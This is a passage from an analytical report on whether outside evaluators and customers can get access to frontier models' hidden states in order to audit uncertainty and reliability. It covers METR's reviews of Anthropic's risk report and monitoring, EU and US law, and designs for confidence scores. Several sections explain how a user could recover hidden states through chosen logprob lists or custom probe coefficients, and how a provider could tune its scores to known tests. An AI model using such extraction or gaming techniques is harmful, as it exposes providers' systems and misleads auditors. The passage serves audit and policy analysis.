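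Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But Anthropic had chosen the examples, and they could not run the monitoring on cases of their own. An uncertainty monitor would pose the same problem. A reviewer who reads that it has an AUROC of 0.85 can ask about the test set but can't find out how the monitor performs on a different one.

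Five days before METR published that review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a different arrangement, in which a METR team has begun to receive "employee-like access". The company wants to narrow the gap between what it and evaluators understand about its systems. Employee-like access could include hidden states, since some Anthropic researchers work with them, but the phrase doesn't specify whether it does.

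On 5 November, METR published two reports from a high-access assessment. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators had a private version of that report and extensive other non-public data. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

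The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows that when evaluators get deeper access, the public may have to take more of their findings on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. The October reviewers had much less information than the November evaluators, but Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review.

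This might be less of a problem for a reliability audit. Its main results would be a few numbers, such as the AUROC of a probe and of the model's stated confidence on the same answers, and publishing them would reveal almost nothing about how the developer trained the model. A developer could still want to suppress an embarrassing result, so the contract would need to include the right to publish from the start.

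### The law in December 2026

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the information its provider has supplied is not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale harms associated with the most capable models. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, and a provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

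Article 92 allows the Commission to request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code alone would not be enough to run a probe, because computing a hidden state also requires the weights. The article does not mention activations. Its wording about technical means looks broad enough to cover them, but a provider could dispute whether access to them is "appropriate" for a particular evaluation.

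The power is also available only to the Commission, though the Commission could appoint experts from a hospital, a university group or a nonprofit.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, deals with external evaluators more directly. Signatories should give evaluators "appropriate" model access, information and time. For most evaluations, at least 20 business days is appropriate. Charnock and colleagues note that "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and that the Code does not specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access. An evaluator could argue for access to hidden states under the Code, but the Code does not guarantee it.

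Charnock and colleagues propose a way to fill this gap by matching each of the Code's standards to a level of access:

| Standard in the Code | Proposed access | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box | None |
| State of the art | Grey-box | Some |
| More innovative | White-box | All |

The researchers suggest the lowest level for minor updates and low-risk models, the middle level for releases with a significant jump in capability, and the highest level for step changes or when the release decision depends on the evaluation. This is their interpretation and does not bind any signatory. The researchers also expect the standards to change over time.

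AEF-1, a separate standard for external evaluations, is more flexible. It requires enough technical access "to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated," so the access required depends on the claim being tested. An evaluator can test a developer's claim that its model is right 90% of the time using only the model's text output, but that output is not enough to test a claim that the model's hidden states reveal likely errors.

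All these rules are also limited as checks on ordinary reliability. The Code's external evaluations concern systemic risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. A model that confidently misstates drug doses could harm many patients and still fall outside that category. Brundage and colleagues propose a broader scope for audits that includes harm from unreliable performance, but their framework is only a proposal too.

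No US federal law entitles an evaluator to a frontier model's activations, or to any other access to the model. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, and the news site Transformer described them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan introduced the original version of the FRONTIER Act in July, and Goyal and colleagues cite it as an example of proposed audit requirements. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

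Evaluators working inside a company would still need permission to read hidden states, just as employees do. The OpenAI investigators worked on the premises but could not query the main model. A law that guaranteed evaluators an office but let the company choose what data they could see would preserve much of the discretion that Brundage and colleagues describe.

State law has not filled the gap. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, but defines them narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face hack did not trigger mandatory reporting. A pattern of confident wrong answers would be even less likely to trigger it.

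Voluntary commitments go further than the law in some respects. In 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Anthropic, includes a pledge to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. A company that makes this pledge can still decide what its evaluator may see.

### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Developers may refuse access even when they have no problems to conceal. Goyal and colleagues report that the main objections are the risks of exposing trade secrets and personal information. Outsiders have already extracted training data through ordinary API access, and activations would reveal more. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of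 its computing and training are commercially sensitive.

The usual reply is that evaluators can work with sensitive material without taking it away. Casper and colleagues propose that evaluators run analyses through an interface on the developer's servers, work in secure rooms on the developer's premises, and sign contracts with penalties for leaks. Charnock and colleagues list controls that other industries use, including accounts that expire, access limited to what the task requires, escorts, and logs of every file opened. With such controls, an evaluator could fit a probe on the developer's machines and leave with only the scores and error rates.

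This reply is convincing for weights and trade secrets, because the evaluator never holds a copy of either. But an evaluator can still remember a model's hidden size or a training method, and someone can still misuse a logged account. The controls also need people to run them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have no staff with the right experience, or none with time to spare, and that long evaluations can delay a release.

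The privacy risk depends on whose questions the evaluator uses. Hidden states computed from the evaluator's own test questions contain no customer data, so a basic test of an uncertainty probe raises little privacy concern. But such a test may overstate how well the probe works for customers, because probes often do worse on questions unlike their training set. The best check would use a sample of real conversations, which may include medical histories or company secrets. The developer could remove names before the evaluator sees the text, but testing the probe as it runs for customers would require hidden states computed from the original wording. If someone else graded the answers, the evaluator could receive only the probe's score and the grade for each answer, without the conversation.

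A company could also use its own auditors. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a team that reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks. Such a team could test a hidden-state monitor after every update, with less risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues warn that in-house auditors raise more doubts about independence than outside ones, and suggest combining an internal head of audit with external specialists.

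Brundage and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how badly self-certification can go. Before the aircraft's two crashes, which killed 346 people, the US aviation regulator had delegated so much authority that Boeing certified 96% of the parts itself. The Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator had full technical access, but 39% of them reported undue pressure from management in internal surveys.

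Outside evaluators who work inside a company are still paid by someone else, but they may come to depend on the company for access. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators, who see a great deal, with a large body of outside auditors, who see little but are more independent. The two groups could check each other's findings on reliability. An embedded team could test whether a developer's probe works and publish its error rate, and any customer with graded answers could then check whether the model made mistakes as often as the team had found.

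## Proposals for giving outsiders an uncertainty signal

A provider could pass on some of the information in its model's hidden states without giving anyone the weights. There are at least five ways to do this:

| Design | What the outsider gets | Who could use it | What it discloses | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored logprobs | Probabilities of some tokens | Any API customer | Part of the last hidden state | Compare them with how often each token appears in repeated samples |
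| Provider's score | One number per answer or claim, from the provider's own probe | Any customer | Very little | Grade answers |
| Hosted probe | Scores from a probe fitted to the customer's grades | Customers with graded answers | Little, if the provider limits the probes | Grade new answers |
| Activations through structured access | Hidden states, or a workspace that holds them | Vetted researchers | The hidden size and possibly much more | Train a probe and test it |
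| Trained confidence | A number in the model's text | Anyone, including chat users | Almost nothing | Grade answers |

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, recommend that companies show approved researchers their models' logits. Finlayson and colleagues argue for keeping logprobs available to customers. Charnock and colleagues are the clearest advocates for sharing activations, which they include in the middle level of access they propose for evaluators. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, argue for training models to express their confidence.

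The provider's score and the hosted probe follow from the research on probes, but nobody seems to have argued publicly that a provider should sell either one. The closest proposal to the hosted probe is from Casper and colleagues, who proposed that evaluators run analyses on the developer's servers.

### Restored logprobs

Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access outside researchers need. They recommend a "research API" that returns logits and keeps old versions of a model available.

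An API could also return the probabilities of tokens the user names. Michaelov and colleagues point out that researchers could then compare answers they had written in advance, including ones the model would rarely produce. A fixed list would also give a probe probabilities for the same tokens on every question, whereas the tokens in a top-20 list vary.

But users who can change the list can also recover far more of the hidden state. In principle, 4,097 logprobs determine the small Llama's last hidden state, and at 20 tokens per request, a user could collect them in 205 requests with the same prompt. A provider could prevent this by fixing one list for each account.

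A customer can check an API's logprobs using only the text it returns. If the API gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 as the next token, about 700 of 1,000 unmodified random samples should continue with it. But even accurate logprobs may be a poor measure of a reasoning model's uncertainty. Once the model has settled on "Paris" in its reasoning, the probability of writing "Paris" in the final answer may be close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

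### A score from the provider's own probe

A provider that already runs probes on its model could return an uncertainty score with each answer, using as little compute as Google reported for its misuse probes.

A provider might also return an uncertainty score before the model answers. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained probes on hidden states from before and after the answer in five open models. On factual questions, the pre-answer probes had an average AUROC of 0.696 and the post-answer probes 0.756. Kale then trained a predictor to reproduce the post-answer probe's scores from the pre-answer hidden state, which raised the pre-answer AUROC to 0.731. Post-answer estimates took 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation, so a provider could use the predictor's score to decide whether to search for evidence before answering. The gain was smaller in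 mathematics (from 0.634 to 0.652), and the predictors did much worse when tested on a different domain.

Google has offered a related score. When Gemini bases an answer on search results or a customer's documents, the API returns metadata that links passages of the answer to their sources. According to Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata* reference page, the metadata can include confidence scores between 0 and 1 for how well each source supports a claim. For Gemini 2.0 and earlier, the list of scores has one for each source. For Gemini 2.5 and later, the list is empty, and Google tells developers to ignore it.

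Some developers may have lost the scores without warning. In a forum thread, *gemini‑2.0 suddenly drops confidenceScore when grounding with a data store ?*, one developer reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash had stopped returning them. An earlier response had rated two sources at 0.954 and 0.977. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned scores at that point, but the documentation now describes the reverse. Either Google changed the feature more than once or the documentation leaves out some exceptions.

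Those scores measured support, not correctness. If a hospital's document lists an outdated dose, an answer that repeats the dose could deserve a score of 0.98 and still be wrong. Google does not disclose whether it computed the scores from hidden states. The same page describes another score, for how likely a Google search is to help with a prompt. That is closer to an estimate of what information the model lacks, but a question about today's weather should score high no matter how good the model is.

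### Running a customer's probe on the provider's servers

A hospital might prefer a probe trained on its own questions. It could upload a few thousand graded answers, and the provider's server would fit a probe to the matching hidden states. The server would return that probe's score with later requests, and the hospital would never see a hidden state. Bucknall and Trager describe this possibility in their list of access types, noting that a researcher may not need to view activations to train a probe on them. They left it out of their recommended API, along with all other access to a model's internals.

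Keeping hidden states on the server does not protect them if customers can choose the probe's coefficients. Take the hidden state (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) from the toy example of a probe. A customer who submits $w = (1, 0, 0)$ and $b = 0$ gets back $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$. Inverting the sigmoid gives

$$\log\frac{0.69}{1 - 0.69} = 0.80$$

which is the first entry. Two more probes reveal the others, and 4,096 would reveal a complete hidden state of the small Llama. Rounding the scores helps only a little, because the customer can use larger coefficients to magnify small differences.

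The provider can prevent most of this by fitting the coefficients itself, keeping them secret and allowing each account only a few probes. Ten linear probes measure at most ten of the 4,096 dimensions, and the customer doesn't know which ten. The provider would also have to choose the layer, since letting customers pick from a list would reveal how many layers the model has. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought that any such service would reveal a lot about a model's architecture. Another thought researchers could study some internal structure without seeing the numbers.

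After an update, the provider could recompute the hidden states for the hospital's stored questions, but the hospital would still have to grade any answers that had changed.

### Activations for vetted researchers

Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled interface that makes the model hard to copy or misuse. Bucknall and Trager suggest giving more trusted researchers more sensitive access, with an independent board judging each project. They also describe an idea from the organization OpenMined, in which auditors write code using mock pieces of the system and the developer then runs that code on the real system. A researcher could develop a probe this way and receive only its error rates, while a more trusted researcher could receive the hidden states themselves.

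Bucknall and Trager list access to activations but do not recommend it, because activations are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. Immaturity is a weaker objection now than in 2023, since Google has put probes into production. Sensitivity is still a concern. They warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximately infer the weights "without significant difficulty".

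That risk depends on which activations the interface returns. If a layer only multiplied its input by a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, then 4,096 linearly independent inputs and their outputs would determine the matrix exactly. Real layers are more complicated, but input-output pairs would still greatly help someone copy them. An interface that returned only layer 20's activations would not supply these pairs for any single layer, so the user would have to work out twenty layers at once. One well-chosen layer is often enough for a probe.

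Charnock and colleagues also discuss secure enclaves, protected hardware that runs a computation without exposing the data. These require all parties to be online at the same time, and such tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large computations. Security experts are still working out the rules for third-party access. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* describes a taskforce of labs, evaluators and security specialists that the British think tank has set up to examine the risks.

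Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an independently mediated access program, which would reduce the model developer's control over who gets access. This would suit research more than everyday use. A researcher could find out whether a closed model's hidden states signal uncertainty that its text doesn't express, but a hospital that wants a score for every answer would need one of the other designs.

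### What a single number leaves out

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that a score is often not enough. They write about AI agents that pass work to one another. An agent may choose a search query with a probability of 0.95, or it may choose the same query at 0.36 over two others at 0.34 and 0.30. The next component receives the same query in both cases.

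In June 2026 they tested what information the next component needs. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered HotpotQA questions by writing a search query and reading the results. The researchers ran each question 20 times, computed the semantic entropy of the answers, and labeled the question as high or low uncertainty. A second component then tried to recover that label from what the first had passed on:

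| What the first component passes on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 0.703 |
| Answer and a single uncertainty score | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| Answer and information from the hidden state | 0.874 | 0.893 |

The hidden state was clearly the best source, but this does not show that a single number is inadequate. A classifier that uses the hidden state also produces one number, and that number achieved the 0.874. If the first component had computed that number and passed it on, the second could have ranked the questions just as well. The score in the experiment was less informative than a trained probe's would have been.

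The labels also favor the hidden state somewhat, because they record how much the model's answers varied, not whether those answers were right. Accuracy is hard to interpret too, because about 79% of the questions counted as highly uncertain under the paper's strict threshold. If the comparison used that threshold, always guessing "uncertain" would have matched the accuracy of the description in words.

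The better argument for passing on more than one number is that different problems need different responses, such as asking for clarification when a question is vague or searching again when search results conflict. One score can't distinguish these problems, but a provider could return separate scores for each claim or each kind of problem. Passing on the hidden state would preserve more information, but only a component built to use that model's hidden states could use it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out black-box models and systems that combine models from different companies.

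### Training the model to state its confidence

A model can be trained to state its confidence in its answers, which requires no new API field. Experiments in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) suggest that a model stores an evaluation of its answer and retrieves it when asked how confident it is. Altering the hidden state just after the answer raised or lowered the stated confidence. Token probabilities did not fully explain the stated confidence.

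In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a probe to teach a model to state better-calibrated confidence. They trained the probe on the hidden state between Qwen3-14B's reasoning and its answer, using 10,000 TriviaQA questions. On three other sets of factual questions, the model's stated confidence had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.542, compared with about 0.056 for the probe.

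The researchers then had the model answer each training question 20 times and replaced its stated confidence with the probe's score. In one case, the model wrongly named York as the first British European City of Culture and gave a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 0.665, so they changed 85 to 66 wherever it appeared and left the rest of the text unchanged. They used another language model to filter out examples whose wording no longer fitted the number, such as "definitely true" next to 35. They then fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on the edited text, giving extra weight to the few tokens that state the confidence.

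The new model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024 on TriviaQA, a large improvement from 0.178, and 0.113 on the three other sets. Replacing each number with the probe's average over all 20 attempts at the question lowered the ECE on those three sets to 0.099. The probe itself was still better calibrated. Without the replacement step, the fine-tuned model was almost as badly calibrated as the original, so the gain came from the new numbers.

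A version trained on the share of the 20 attempts that were correct did worse than the one trained on probe scores. Customers who can fine-tune a closed model could calculate that share by grading answers, but only the developer could produce the probe scores. The developer would therefore have an advantage even if everyone received only text.

Guo and colleagues trained stated confidence with reinforcement learning and no probe. The model earns $2p - p^2$ for a right answer stated with confidence $p$, and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If its real chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is

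$$q(2p - p^2) - (1 - q)p^2 = 2qp - p^2$$

which is highest when $p = q$. At a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and stating 0.95 earns only 0.24. Training cut the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and left accuracy about the same. Before training, 89% of the wrong answers came with a confidence above 0.7, and afterwards only 4% did.

They also trained a model to flag uncertain steps while it reasons, so that a search can start before the model commits to an answer. On their development questions, training raised the share of wrong answers sent to a search from 15% to 88%. But they used a hidden-state probe to choose which flags triggered a search, so an outsider who saw only the flags would have needed another way to choose.

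These methods do not always work. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried to teach a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to state a confidence based on how consistent its answers were. The preregistered version failed, and only a variant devised afterwards succeeded. The probe from Xi and colleagues mostly detected which questions the model could answer, and its AUROC for ranking right and wrong answers to the same question was only 0.65. On mathematics problems its ranking still worked, but its probabilities were miscalibrated.

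Later training could also pull the stated number away from the hidden states again, and outsiders couldn't confirm this from the text alone.

### Auditing a score using only text

Any customer who can grade answers can check a published score, whether it comes from a probe or from the model's text. Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 answers with a score of 0.9 and finds that 850 are right. The 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy is

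$$0.85 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{1000}} = 0.85 \pm 0.022$$

or about 0.83 to 0.87. The score of 0.9 lies outside it, so the score is overconfident on these questions, probably by three to seven percentage points. With 100 answers and 85 right, the interval would run from 0.78 to 0.92, and the auditor couldn't rule out that 0.9 was accurate.

Real errors can be much larger. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's forecasts were right only 70% of the time when it stated a confidence of 0.93, and 44% of the time when it stated 0.75. Even 100 independent forecasts at 0.93 would have been enough to reveal an error that large. A probe on the same model's hidden states had an expected calibration error of 0.044, versus 0.093 for the stated confidence.

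The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. Ten answers to one question provide less evidence than answers to ten questions, because a model that lacks the relevant fact will probably get all ten wrong. The auditor may also have to request more than 1,000 answers. If only one in five gets a score of 0.9, the auditor has to request 5,000 to collect 1,000 with that score, though only those 1,000 need grading.

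### What such an audit misses

An audit covers only the probe that was running when the auditor collected the answers. The provider could replace the probe the next day without changing the model, and the answers would look the same. Publishing a version number for the probe would help, as would letting customers submit old text for scoring. A customer could then submit the same 100 questions and answers every week. If the scores moved by more than their usual random variation, the customer would know, without grading any answers, that the probe or the model had changed.

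A provider could also tune its scores to known tests, just as it could tune a model's stated confidence. An auditor can guard against this by using new private questions. The provider sees these questions as soon as the auditor sends them, so the auditor should not reuse them to test the next version's calibration.

Even when the provider is honest, an audit that pools domains can hide poor calibration in a new one. Suppose the 1,000 answers with a score of 0.9 include 800 on general medicine, of which 760 are right, and 200 on cardiology, of which 90 are right. The total is still 850, so the score is too high by only 5 percentage points overall, but it is too high by 45 points for cardiology.

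### Whether providers would offer a score

Bucknall and Trager expect the cost of providing deeper access to discourage developers who don't benefit from the outside research. Computing costs are unlikely to be the main obstacle to providing a single confidence score. If a model gave a wrong drug dose, a low score would be written evidence that the provider had a warning, while a high score could look like a broken promise. Scores would also make providers easier to compare, which would appeal only to those that expect to do well.

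A cautious provider might set every confidence score low. An audit would reveal this, because answers scored 0.5 would be right far more than half the time.

Providers also have commercial reasons to offer a score. They could charge for it, or use it to send difficult questions to a more expensive model. Customers in medicine, law or finance might use a model for more of their work if they knew which answers to check.

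Buyers such as hospital groups could also require uncertainty scores in their contracts, along with notice of changes to the probe and the right to publish audits. This would not depend on providers' legal duties, which barely cover ordinary reliability. However, Google dropped two simpler signals, logprobs and its grounding scores, from newer models despite demand from developers. A large buyer has more leverage, especially if it could switch to an open-weight model and run its own probe.

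External calibrators somewhat reduce the demand for uncertainty scores from providers. Hayes and colleagues released code that adds Pinocchio's estimates to a program with two extra lines, so a buyer can get a score without the provider's cooperation. A provider's score would have to beat that one to be worth paying for. Buyers can test this by grading one set of answers and comparing the AUROC of both scores.

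A better score can also make people less careful. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) warns that users may defer to a high-confidence answer even when the reasoning behind it is flawed. A hospital that sends only low-scoring answers to a reviewer would miss errors among the high-scoring ones, so it should also grade a random sample of those.
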